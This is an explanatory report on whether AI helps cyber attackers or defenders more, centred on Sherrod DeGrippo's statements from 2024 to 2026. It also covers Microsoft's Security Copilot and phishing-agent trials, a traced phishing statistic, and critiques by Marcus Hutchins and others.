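# Sherrod DeGrippo on whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more

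## Who is Sherrod DeGrippo, and what has she said about AI in attack and defense?

Sherrod DeGrippo has worked in computer security for more than 20 years and leads threat intelligence at Unit 42, the research and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Before that, she spent about three years at Microsoft. In interviews, at conferences and on the podcast she hosted for Microsoft, she has often talked about how attackers and defenders use artificial intelligence (AI). People in the field disagree about which side gains more from it.

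Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division, described Sherrod DeGrippo's career when he interviewed her for the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast. She was a network security analyst at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, and held posts at the security companies Secureworks and Symantec. At Nexium she led a red team service, whose staff break into clients' systems, with permission, to find weak points. She then became vice president of threat research and detection at Proofpoint, an email security company. In March 2024 she said on The Six Five's technology webcast *The Intersection of AI and Threat Intelligence* that she had been at Microsoft for a year. She rose there from director of threat intelligence strategy to general manager.

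DeGrippo moved from Microsoft to Palo Alto Networks between March 13 and August 3, 2026, and the timing matters for judging what she said that year. She was still at Microsoft when she spoke to Leatherman, some time after March 13, and her Palo Alto Networks biography, *Sherrod DeGrippo*, lists a post she co-wrote there on August 3. Joseph (2026), in *Sherrod DeGrippo*, announced the move in the August issue of Cyber Magazine.

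### The terms, and three different claims

People in her field call anyone who carries out cyberattacks a threat actor, whether the attacker works for a state or for money. An attack usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the threat actor looks for people to deceive and software to exploit. The threat actor often gets in by phishing, which means sending a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Once inside, the intruder spreads to other machines, then spies, steals data or demands a ransom. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes after first getting in to reach another machine or gain higher privileges.

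On the defending side, a security operations center (SOC) watches an organization's systems. Its staff triage alerts, deciding which need attention first, and respond to intrusions. Detection engineers write and refine the rules that software uses to recognize attacks. Threat intelligence is the study of who attacks, how and why. DeGrippo told The Six Five that Microsoft gave its analysts' findings to customers and built those findings into its security products.

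Attackers and defenders can use AI at almost any of these points. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can draft a phishing message or a detection rule. An AI agent can use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. DeGrippo promoted Microsoft's Security Copilot, a generative AI assistant for security staff that the company called Copilot for Security in 2024.

The offense-defense balance is how the cost and success of attacking compare with the cost and success of defending. People easily confuse three claims about how AI affects it. The most modest is that AI helps both sides. A few good examples from each side are enough to establish that, and someone who accepts it can still think attackers are winning.

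Parity, meaning that defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, is a stronger claim. Showing it would require measuring both gains on a common scale, which a list of uses cannot do. An hour saved writing a detection rule may be worth much more or much less than an hour saved writing a phishing message.

The boldest claim is that defenders end up ahead. Showing that AI helps both sides equally would not prove it. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 to mount and $10,000 to stop. If AI halves both costs, the defender still pays ten times as much as the attacker.

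### What she said, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, Microsoft published *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), its research with OpenAI on how known threat actors from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran were using language models. A month later, DeGrippo told The Six Five that these groups were using AI as "an early tool just like we are", for research and for choosing targets. For example, a North Korean group that Microsoft tracks as Emerald Sleet used language models to read up on publicly reported software flaws, including one in Microsoft's own support diagnostic tool. Microsoft described this example again in *AI as tradecraft* (2026).

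"Just like we are" is a remark about timing, as both attackers and defenders were still experimenting with AI. DeGrippo did not compare how much each side benefited. The setting was also commercial, since Microsoft was about to put Copilot for Security on general sale and much of the interview was about it.

She was more specific that August, at the Black Hat security conference. In SiliconANGLE's *AI’s role in defending against global threats* (2024), she said threat actors mostly used language models as anyone else might, to do research and improve their writing, including phishing emails. She said Microsoft was not seeing them use the models to make malware beyond what they could make before. She described a language model as an interface to data, and interfaces as tools that people can use "for good or evil". This supports only the modest claim, because a tool can be open to everybody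 and still help one side more if that side has more work of the kind the tool does well.

In a January 2026 episode of her own podcast, The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Fact vs Hype* (2026), DeGrippo doubted that threat actors would push AI "to the edge of the possible". Her guests were Crane Hassold, a security researcher at Microsoft, and Chloé Messdaghi, who works on AI governance and security risk. DeGrippo argued from the psychology of threat actors that most of them, even many sophisticated ones, stop once they have what they came for. If an AI-written email is passable and brings in money, they have no reason to improve it. She made an exception for "apex" actors, the few most capable and persistent groups, which she called rarer and more dangerous. She was also enthusiastic about AI for defense, and thought it could produce "super-powered" detection engineers.

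DeGrippo then asked her guests whether AI shifts the balance of power toward threat actors or defenders, and who was winning. Messdaghi said that an organization using AI for defense is winning, provided it prepares properly and knows what systems it has. "I think 100% it helps defenders more than the threat actors," Hassold said, because defenders have clearer and easier uses for it. DeGrippo did not answer the question herself. She went on to compare AI to an electric nail gun, which does damage when people use it on jobs that do not call for one.

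The podcast's transcript attributes to DeGrippo a long argument that AI-written phishing emails hardly matter because defenders can catch them by other signs, but the speaker is almost certainly Hassold. The passage continues a point he was making and ends with the speaker offering Messdaghi a turn before he goes "off the rails", a joke that DeGrippo then picks up.

Her tone became more urgent in March. On March 6 Microsoft published its report on how attackers use AI, and DeGrippo discussed the subject with The Register, a technology news site. She said AI agents let criminals and state hackers hand off the "janitorial-type work" of an attack, according to *AI agents lower barriers for cybercriminals, Microsoft warns* (2026). The phrase covers chores such as reconnaissance and running an attack's servers and domains. A summary of the Register article, daily.dev's *Manage attack infrastructure?*,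 adds that defenders could still detect AI-generated malware, which lagged behind human-written malware, but that agents were lowering the barrier for less skilled criminals.

In the FBI interview, she described an agent that attackers might build to watch for newly published software flaws, find the affected code and try to write an exploit. She thought threat actors had "likely" begun building such agents, though this was an informed guess rather than something she reported seeing. She also said AI makes previously stolen data more useful. A gang that stole 20 terabytes of email once had no practical way to search it for passwords or talk of mergers, but can now do so with a language model. She said defenders "have to fight fire with fire."

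Most of that conversation, however, was about an FBI campaign for ten basic security measures, which Leatherman had invited her to discuss. She thought organizations already know what to do but don't do it because they lack money, staff and time. If she is right, much of the outcome depends on ordinary maintenance, regardless of which side has the better AI.

*Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface*, a Microsoft post from April 2, 2026, takes the case for alarm further. It says the barrier to launching sophisticated attacks "has collapsed" and that a motivated individual can now do what once took the resources of a state or an organized criminal group. It also says humans still direct most of these attacks, as they do most defense. Its author writes in the first person as a speaker at RSAC, a large annual security conference. That would fit DeGrippo, but her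 authorship is unconfirmed, so it is safer to attribute the post to Microsoft.

She made her next major statement for Unit 42, at a press briefing in New York on August 26. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) quotes her as saying that AI had "seeped into every part of what threat actors do", from writing malware at scale to negotiating ransoms. She said fully agentic attacks, in which AI agents would handle every stage at once, were "not far" off, but that for now attackers were automating "piece by piece by piece". In her view, nobody was fully prepared. The claim that AI has shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers came from Unit 42 and Sam Rubin, the senior vice president who runs it, and Kapko does not attribute it to DeGrippo.

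Evidence for DeGrippo's forecast about agents soon appeared, although it came from her own unit. A week after the forecast, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) described an intruder who used autonomous AI agents to breach a company's network within hours. In November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described attackers who broke into their targets autonomously with an agent framework called Cairn.

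### Did she claim parity, and what changed in 2026?

DeGrippo has said many times that attackers and defenders both gain from AI, but she does not say in any of these statements that defenders gain as much as attackers do. Anyone who credits her with that view is inferring it, mainly from the matching terms she uses for the two sides, such as an early tool for both, an interface for good or evil, and fire against fire. The inference is understandable, but "fight fire with fire" is advice to defenders that would be good even if they were losing. She raised the claim that defenders come out ahead as a question to other people.

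But her picture of attackers changed between January and August 2026. Better models are the most obvious cause. In April Anthropic brought Palo Alto Networks and other companies into Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. Kapko reported that Unit 42 estimated at the time that attackers would have the same capabilities within a year, and five months later Rubin said the early waves had arrived. By then Palo Alto Networks had also spent months in OpenAI's Daybreak program, according to Jones (2026) in *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*. The evidence from real attacks had changed too. In March threat actors were only starting to experiment with agents, according to Leatherman's summary of Microsoft's findings for the FBI podcast. In August Unit 42 was investigating an intrusion in which an attacker had used an agentic framework against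 one of its customers.

Her change of employer does not explain her new tone very well, because she was still at Microsoft when she talked about janitorial work and fighting fire with fire. The industry's mood was also changing that month. SiliconANGLE's *Adversaries log in* (2026), reporting from RSAC, contrasted the apparent balance of a year earlier with an industry now trying to catch up. In October, after she had left, Microsoft itself warned that AI had given threat actors the advantage, according to *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026). Microsoft and her new employer both sell security products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from disinterested parties, but it is still a reason to doubt that the new job alone changed her tone.

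The move may still have affected her emphasis in a less cynical way, by changing the data she sees. She told the FBI podcast's listeners never to sit through a talk about threats without "demanding to know where the data is coming from". Her data at Microsoft came from about 1.5 billion devices, where ordinary attacks are bound to dominate. Unit 42 investigates serious breaches and tests frontier models, so she will probably see more there of what AI can do at its worst.

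January and August also contradict each other less than they seem to. DeGrippo argued in January that attackers take the path of least resistance, which implies restraint only while advanced AI is hard to use. Such attackers will not push the limits of AI themselves, but they will download a tool once somebody else has built it. Cairn is open-source, so the attackers that Unit 42 described did not have to build their own agent framework. In the campaigns that *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracked, the agents also worked with standard hacking tools.

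## How does AI help defenders, and how much has been measured?

At Microsoft, DeGrippo mostly drew her examples of defensive AI from Security Copilot. Analysts ask it questions in plain language inside Microsoft's security software and get answers based on their organization's security data and Microsoft's threat intelligence.

### How Security Copilot answers a question

An analyst who sees an unfamiliar web address in an alert can type a prompt asking whether any known threat actor uses it and who in the company has clicked on it. Beginners can start from a "promptbook" of ready-made prompts, which DeGrippo compared on The Six Five to painting by numbers.

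A language model cannot answer the analyst's question from its training alone, because its training ended some time ago and did not include the company's records. Other software has to fetch the facts first. Brandon Dixon, a product manager for Copilot, explained the method to DeGrippo on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Microsoft Secure in San Francisco* (2024), using a weather forecast as his example. A plug-in, which connects the model to an outside source, collects the forecast and gives it to the model, which summarizes it. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. For the analyst, the material would be the company's alerts and click records, along with Microsoft's files on threat actors. DeGrippo, who worked with the teams that produce those files, told IT Brew in *How Microsoft’s Threat Intelligence team uses AI to catch threats* that analysts curate them by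 hand from many years of investigations.

The model then writes an answer. The prompt, the retrieved material and the answer must all fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. Earlier questions stay in the window too, so the analyst can ask what else "that person" opened without repeating the name.

An analyst should check the original records before, say, locking an employee's account. Even when the sources are carefully curated, the retrieval can miss a relevant record, and the model's answer can include claims that no record supports. In April 2024, a person also had to lock the account. Dixon said that Copilot read information and gave responses, and that his team wanted it to take actions such as isolating a user. They were still working out when it should need permission.

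### The uses DeGrippo describes

DeGrippo, who began her career in detection engineering, gave her most specific account of that work on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast in January 2026. Many detection rules rely on regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns that is hard to write, even for good analysts. She described asking an AI for an expression that matches several features of an attack, then refining it with the AI until the rule is precise.

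In a made-up example, criminals are imitating Examplebank, whose real site is examplebank.com, with emails from domains like examplebank-login4.com. The analyst has 50 of these emails and 10,000 ordinary ones to test a rule on.

The AI's first draft flags any sender whose address contains "examplebank". It catches all 50 phishing emails but also flags 300 real messages from the bank. When the analyst asks for a narrower rule, the AI suggests `^examplebank-[a-z]+[0-9]+\.com$`, which matches the bank's name, a hyphen, a word, a number and ".com". This rule raises only four false alarms, all from examplebank-events2026.com, the site of a real conference. A third draft flags only the words "login", "verify" and "secure" in the word position. It removes the false alarms but misses two phishing emails from examplebank-update7.com, so the analyst adds "update" and runs the test again.

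With the AI's help, the analyst doesn't have to struggle with the notation. The team still has to supply good test data and decide which mistakes are acceptable, and the criminals can avoid the rule by using a different word.

Attackers often disguise their scripts, or short programs, so that a reader cannot easily tell what they do. DeGrippo said on The Six Five that Copilot can explain each step of such a script. She said new users tend to ask it for one kind of thing, such as the reputation of an internet address, for about the first ten days. Experienced users combine its answers to learn what the script did, where it connected and who clicked on the link.

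DeGrippo thought executives were one of the most interesting groups of users. A security chief who hears that a threat actor is "hammering on our front door" can ask Copilot about that actor, get 20 pages, and have Copilot shorten that to two paragraphs for the board.

DeGrippo described Copilot as a coach that junior staff can ask questions without embarrassment. In April 2024 she said it might raise someone who rates their own coding a D minus to a C plus or a B. But she said it was "not a magic pill" and did not expect it to turn a junior analyst into a senior one.

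### What the tool does badly

Crane Hassold, DeGrippo's Microsoft colleague and a guest on her podcast, had tried for years to get AI to do one of the central jobs in threat intelligence. He gave it technical traces that he knew belonged to one campaign or threat actor and asked, with many different prompts, for a concise summary he could paste into a report. "I cannot tell you how terrible it is," he said on the podcast. The AI repeated the information without what he called the "so-what", an explanation of why a threat matters and what the reader should do about it.

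Hassold was describing a different task from DeGrippo's board briefing, so his complaint doesn't directly contradict her example. Her security chief wants AI to shorten 20 pages that human analysts have largely worked out already, while Hassold wanted it to supply the analysis itself. He was reporting one person's experience and did not name the product, so his complaint is a poor guide to how often such summaries fail. He also expected AI to overcome limits like these in five or ten years.

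Hassold offered the story as an example of the nail gun comparison DeGrippo used to warn against using AI on jobs that don't need it. DeGrippo also found it odd that people who expect their phones and cars to go wrong treat AI as infallible. She advised learning AI properly, like any power tool.

### From assistant to agents

Microsoft has since built the software that Dixon wanted in 2024, which can take action, and most of it now belongs to a separate product, Microsoft Perception. *Microsoft's Latest Security Play* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft launched it as "Project Perception" on July 27, 2026, and did not talk about Security Copilot at the event. Perception coordinates three kinds of AI agents. Red agents simulate attacks to find weak points, blue agents sort alerts and investigate, and green agents fix weaknesses.

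Perception went on general sale on November 17. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, reported that four blue agents and a reconnaissance agent were ready, while integrations with other products and a feature for shielding vulnerable software remained in preview. One of the new agents writes detection rules, which DeGrippo had described doing in conversation with an AI. According to Microsoft (2026), another can triage about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue, but that figure doesn't measure how often its verdicts are right.

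Microsoft still sells Security Copilot. It calls Copilot "AI that assists" and Perception "AI that acts", and describes them as complementary, with separate prices. Copilot should also be reaching more customers than before. Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) announced that Microsoft 365 E5, a premium business subscription, would include it. *Security Copilot Included In Microsoft 365 E5 And E7* (Nair, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the E7 plan included it too.

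If agents do the routine work, the analyst's job changes. Microsoft's Defender Experts team, which handles incidents for customers, expects analysts to become "orchestrators of governed action". It is unconfirmed whether DeGrippo has made the same forecast. Trent (2026), in *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, says analysts will spend less time clicking through the same few investigation steps and more time judging the agents' reasoning and deciding what the agents may touch.

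### The trials of Security Copilot

Microsoft's own staff ran most of the studies described here. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested 149 novices and 147 security professionals. A randomly chosen half of each group used Microsoft's Defender software with Copilot, and the other half used it without Copilot. All participants worked through a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated financial fraud run from a hijacked mailbox. They answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

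| | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score (out of 15) | 9.07 | 9.74 | 7.15 | 9.67 |
| Key facts in the summary (out of 15) | 4.67 | 6.95 | 5.89 | 10.61 |
| Time saved at equal accuracy | – | 23% | – | 26% |

Copilot raised accuracy by 35% for novices and 7% for professionals, which fits DeGrippo's view that it helps people most where they are weak. The trial did not test whether novices did better afterwards with Copilot switched off, so it is not evidence that Copilot coaches them. The two groups are also hard to compare, because the novices wrote fuller summaries than the professionals even without Copilot.

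Professionals using Copilot were about 12% more accurate at analyzing scripts, but no better at reporting on the incident or choosing a response. Choosing a response also took them 26% longer. Edelman and colleagues suspected the slowdown was because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open, which matters on a short task.

The summaries are the weakest part of the evidence. A language model graded them by counting how many of 15 key facts each one contained, and the researchers did not ask it to check for invented claims. A summary could score well even if it contained false statements or lacked the "so-what" that Hassold found missing, so the trial is compatible with his experience.

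Edelman and colleagues also acknowledged that the tasks closely matched what Copilot can do, and that real work will match it less well. They noted too that the professionals could not use the other tools they normally use.

The trial also gives a reason to be wary of testimonials. Novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only five minutes longer, partly because many in that group gave up. In a Microsoft promotional post, a manager on the Defender Experts team shows how Copilot helps analysts write up incidents 90% faster. Professionals in the trial wrote their summaries 46% faster at equal quality.

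Microsoft also ran a trial with IT administrators, who maintain systems and usually do not hunt for intruders. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) reports that Copilot made them more accurate too.

### Evidence from live operations

Analysts in a trial know that the attack is not real. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) studied real incidents instead in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, comparing 89 adopters of generative AI with 88 non-adopters. By the third month, the adopters' average time to resolve an incident had fallen by about 30% relative to that of non-adopters.

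These organizations were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the AI may not have caused the difference. An organization that buys a new AI tool may also be hiring analysts or improving its procedures, and the authors say they cannot rule out such explanations.

Incidents can be resolved quickly but carelessly. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) partly addressed this by measuring how often organizations had to reopen incidents they had closed. Adopters reopened incidents less often. They also had fewer alerts per incident and took less time to classify possible data leaks and to resolve conflicts between device policies. These results are also associations, so it is again uncertain whether AI caused the improvements.

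### The phishing agent

Microsoft's most impressive result comes from a trial of an AI agent that triages emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 outside analysts and gave each 25 such emails to sort. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 saw the emails in that order without knowing an AI was involved. Bono found that analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute.

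Bono estimated from the trial's results that 83% of that gain comes from emails the analysts never have to read. In normal use, the agent closes the reports it classifies as harmless and leaves the rest for analysts to check. About 12 in every 100 reported emails in Bono's sample were malicious, so a perfect filter would remove the other 88 from the analysts' workload.

The figure of 6.5 also depends on the agent making no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails in the sample, but Microsoft's tests on much larger samples suggest it catches about 80% of malicious emails and about 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. When Bono simulated that level of accuracy by planting wrong verdicts, the gain in speed fell to about five times, or three times if a fifth of all reports were malicious.

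Analysts working alone caught 79% of malicious emails. They caught 88% with a perfect agent and 70% with the more realistic one, though the drop from 79% to 70% could be due to chance. At realistic accuracy, the agent saves a great deal of time and raises far fewer false alarms, but the trial provides no evidence that it catches more phishing.

When the agent wrongly called a phishing email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing people the emails the agent has cleared, because they will mostly agree with it. But the analysts still caught 54% of its mistakes, and they would catch none if the agent closed those reports before they saw them. An organization has to decide whether catching those mistakes is worth the hours of reading harmless mail.

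Microsoft promoted the agent by writing that analysts using it "caught up to 6.5x more malicious emails", but left out that the figure was per minute. The total could not have risen that much, because analysts without the agent already caught 79% of the malicious emails. Catching all of them would mean catching only about 1.3 times as many.

### A study from outside Microsoft

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI companion at the University of South Florida and worked alongside the staff of a real SOC for over a year as they used it. The analysts began to adapt the companion to their needs, and the more they did, the more comfortable they became trusting its output. The researchers also report that productivity improved.

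This is useful evidence that AI can fit into a security team's daily work, from people who were not testing a Microsoft product. But they built the system they studied and did not run a randomized trial. Growing trust is also good only if the system is reliable. In Bono's trial, analysts who could see the agent's verdicts were worse at spotting the phishing it had missed.

### Why faster analysts do not prove that defenders keep up

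Microsoft's studies measured speed, accuracy and workload. None counted breaches prevented or measured what attackers gained from AI over the same period. The studies are good evidence that AI helps defenders, but they don't show whether it helps defenders as much as it helps attackers.

The value of an hour saved depends on how fast the attacker works. Suppose a SOC needs ten hours to contain an intruder and AI cuts that to seven, a saving of 30%. If the intruder needs eight hours to find and steal the data, the saving prevents the theft. If AI has already cut the intruder's time to five hours, the intruder steals the data either way. Microsoft contrasts a phishing campaign that took about 14 days with comparable recent activity that took 85 minutes. Two campaigns are too few to establish a trend, but a study of analysts' speed would miss a change like that.

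A team that spends 23% less time on each task can handle about 30% more tasks, which is not enough if attackers use AI to send twice as much convincing phishing. Faster triage may also help little if an organization is slow to fix the problems its analysts find.

Measuring breaches directly would be much harder, because serious ones are rare. If two in every hundred organizations suffered one each year, each group in a study the size of Microsoft's, which compared 89 adopters with 88 non-adopters, would have fewer than two breaches a year on average. A study that small could not detect the difference even if AI halved the risk.

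## Why do outside critics distrust vendors' accounts?

Security vendors can promote AI tools by saying that defenders are winning with AI, because customers will want to share in the success, or that attackers are winning, because customers will want to catch up. Either claim could bring in money whether or not it was true, so neither is much evidence by itself.

Microsoft's account is both hopeful and alarming. Microsoft (2025) wrote in its annual threat review, the *Digital Defense Report 2025*, that AI "benefits both sides", and described its investigators' AI tools under a heading about "shifting the balance". It also called AI-powered defense "essential" because attackers were beginning to move "at the speed of AI". Microsoft wrote in a post promoting the report, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), that older security measures "are no longer enough".

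On Palo Alto Networks' blog in April, Klarich (2026) predicted "autonomous attack agents unlike anything the industry has faced" and warned that organizations without proper safeguards would face "an entirely new class of risk". The company filed the post under "Products and Services". Kapko reported that Sam Rubin spoke of "a generational shift in cybersecurity" at the August briefing. The company based its warnings partly on its own testing. Its testers had early access to powerful models and found as many software flaws as would normally take a year to find, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Outsiders without that access could not repeat the tests.

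Although the two companies give different accounts of who is ahead, both conclude that customers need AI-based defenses. They may be right, but their statements deserve more weight when they weaken the sales pitch. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) reports that attackers exploited identity weaknesses, such as poorly protected accounts, in 89% of Unit 42's investigations. Unit 42's first recommendation, as listed in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), is to require a second proof of identity that phishing cannot steal and to remove permanent administrator privileges, neither of which needs generative AI.

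### One phishing figure, traced to its source

In its April 2026 post, Microsoft wrote that "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%" when threat actors use AI for phishing, compared with roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns. It mistakenly called this a 450% increase. The higher rate is 4.5 times the lower one, which is a 350% increase.

"We are seeing" suggests that Microsoft measured these rates in its customers' email, but the post cites no source for them. Its only footnote is for a different claim and cites the *Digital Defense Report 2025*, where Microsoft gave the same two rates and called the difference "a 4.5x increase". The nearest endnote in that report is attached to a later sentence about profits and cites an academic experiment from 2024.

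Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) reported that experiment in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists around universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. The recruits expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, sent each group a different kind of phishing email and counted how many people clicked the link.

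| Group | What the researchers sent | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One toned-down spam email | 12% |
| Human experts | One email aimed at students and researchers | 54% |
| AI alone | A personal email for each recipient | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | A personal email for each recipient | 56% |

The AI emails did far better than the spam, but no better than the email human experts wrote. Microsoft left out the human result in both places. Without it, readers will naturally take the 12% as the success rate of human phishing, and at least one publication did. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* compared AI attempts with "human ones" in its headline. The figure also appears without the experts' result in a document on Microsoft's marketing site.

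The control email was a weak baseline. The researchers took spam from their own inboxes, found that many email programs blocked it, and edited it until it got through. The groups were also small, at about 25 people each, so the study compared roughly three clicks with 13. With so few people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.5 and 14.

The experiment's serious warning is about cost. Researching four targets and writing to them by hand took Heiding and colleagues about 34 minutes per person. The AI did the same job for about four cents. The experts' single email worked because everyone in the group might want a research position, and it would probably do worse with a more varied audience. The researchers estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when attackers target large groups. They also found that a language model caught 97% of 363 phishing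 emails without flagging any of 18 legitimate ones, yet concluded that such models increase attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders.

Microsoft therefore had a sound reason for concern, but in April it chose a weaker one. Asking where the data in a threat briefing comes from, as DeGrippo advises, would have exposed the problem.

### Marcus Hutchins's case against "machine speed"

Marcus Hutchins is the security researcher who stopped WannaCry, a ransomware worm that infected millions of systems in 2017. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on his site MalwareTech in 2026, he disputes two claims he attributes to vendors: that AI now lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them.

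He first points out that fast automated attacks are much older than generative AI. Language models are slow compared with the SQL Slammer worm, which in 2003 doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes.

But the vendors mostly make a narrower claim, that AI might take over work people usually do after automated tools get an attacker into a network: finding passwords and moving between machines. Hutchins agrees that people still do most of this work, but he thinks a simple script could handle it on most networks, and that criminals haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough. This is an experienced analyst's judgment, and he offers no test of it. If he is right about how simple the work is, an AI agent should be able to do it too.

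Hutchins also argues that attackers were speeding up before they had AI. CrowdStrike (2026), another security vendor, reports that criminals' average breakout time fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The company calls the change in the average a 65% increase in speed, which implies that the time fell by about 40%, from about 48 minutes in 2024. The headline of its press release (CrowdStrike, 2026) put this drop next to an 89% surge in "AI-enabled attacks". Hutchins points out that the company offers little evidence that one caused the other.

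His own evidence is a CrowdStrike graph on which breakout times fall steadily from 2021 to 2025. Only the fall from 2021 to 2022 came before ChatGPT, which was released on November 30, 2022. That fall shows that attackers can get faster without ChatGPT, but it doesn't rule out that AI contributed to the later ones.

Accounts of Unit 42's figures also differ on how much AI contributed. In its press release, Palo Alto Networks said attackers were using AI throughout their attacks, "accelerating attack speeds by 4x". Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) says the time attackers took to steal data fell from five hours to about 72 minutes. This seems to be the same change, but the article says only that AI may be contributing.

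Hutchins also argues that most criminals have little need of AI. They want whatever is cheap and good enough, and they can already rent phishing kits, malware and access to company networks from other criminals. DeGrippo made a very similar point in January 2026 about attackers who stop once they have what they came for. A team that studies cybercriminals has a similar rule, passed on by the threat intelligence company Team Cymru, that ransomware pays too well for gangs to experiment. Like DeGrippo's version, the argument holds only while AI is the harder option.

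DeGrippo and Hutchins share this view of criminals but draw different lessons from it. She advised defenders to fight AI with AI. Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, calls that idea "misguided at best", though he doesn't mention her.

### Why faster triage may not be enough

Hutchins's most useful argument is about what happens after triage. Somebody still has to remove the intruder, lock the stolen accounts and close the way back in. In many organizations the SOC cannot do this alone, and other departments have to agree first. The defenders contain the attack in time only if

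triage time + remediation time < the attacker's time.

Hutchins gives the attacker 29 minutes, the average breakout time, and supposes that remediation takes 30. Even if AI cut triage time to zero, the defenders would finish a minute too late. He says the whole process can take days, in which case saving a few minutes on triage makes no difference.

But 29 minutes is an average, and some intruders take longer to break out. Suppose remediation takes 30 minutes and AI cuts triage from 20 minutes to five, reducing the total from 50 minutes to 35. The team is still too slow to stop the average intruder before breakout, but it can now stop one who needs 40 minutes. Hutchins concedes that any gain in speed lowers attackers' success rate if accuracy holds up. The attack also continues after breakout, so a team that contains an intruder after 35 minutes may have lost a second machine but still prevented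 the theft of data.

AI could also speed up remediation. In 2025 Microsoft described agents that can suspend a suspicious account and start a password reset within seconds. Hutchins would answer that this doesn't require generative AI. Most software that monitors individual computers for attacks can already isolate a machine automatically, and he thinks organizations should let it do so for alerts that are rarely wrong. He would rather make password theft impossible, for example with Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps passwords and similar secrets where an intruder cannot read them.

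He doesn't believe AI favors defenders, either. An attacking agent needs one route to its goal and can usually tell whether a step worked. A defending agent has to make sense of far more data, avoid shutting down legitimate business and check that the intruder is gone. He suspects AI is currently better at attack, partly because AI companies have concentrated on finding software flaws.

### What vendors can say in reply

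Vendors can see activity that outsiders cannot. Microsoft screens about five billion emails a day and has worked with OpenAI to identify threat actors who use language models. In one example prompt that Microsoft published, a supposed cybersecurity student asks how reverse proxies work. These servers relay traffic and can hide where it really goes. If a threat actor sent that prompt, an investigator at the victim's company would probably find no trace of it. Hutchins has studied criminals' servers and source code for over a decade, but he could still miss much of this kind of AI use.

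Readers of vendors' accounts have to trust data they cannot inspect. Vendors can reduce this problem by publishing more of their evidence. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted real AI-enabled attacks using a public catalog of attackers' techniques, and Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches. They published the work through Anthropic, which sells AI models and so has its own interest in the subject.

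Some vendors also make modest claims. ReliaQuest's *How AI Is Used in Practice* reports that AI acted "mainly as a practical multiplier" in the incidents the security company investigated, helping attackers do familiar things faster and to more people. Hutchins similarly tells organizations to prepare for faster versions of existing attacks.

Hutchins's claim that AI-automated attacks are "still extremely rare" may be going out of date. Documented cases increased during 2026 and include the Cairn attacks that Unit 42 reported in November. But they could still be a small share of all attacks, and vendors and journalists most want to write about cases involving AI. Hutchins gives the example of PromptLock, which vendors and news sites called the first AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a New York university's research project that nobody had used in a real attack.

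### Other critics

Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec takes AI more seriously than Hutchins does. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Elze (2026) calls Anthropic's Mythos model a real advance in finding and exploiting software flaws. He objects to the panic around it because most organizations are still breached through phishing, stolen passwords and flaws they already knew about. AI makes these old failings more dangerous by shortening the time defenders have to fix them.

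Elze also doubts that defenders will win by racing attackers. Criminals used to steal card numbers from the checkout systems of large stores, and better monitoring did not end the thefts. They became less profitable when chip cards and encryption left less worth stealing.

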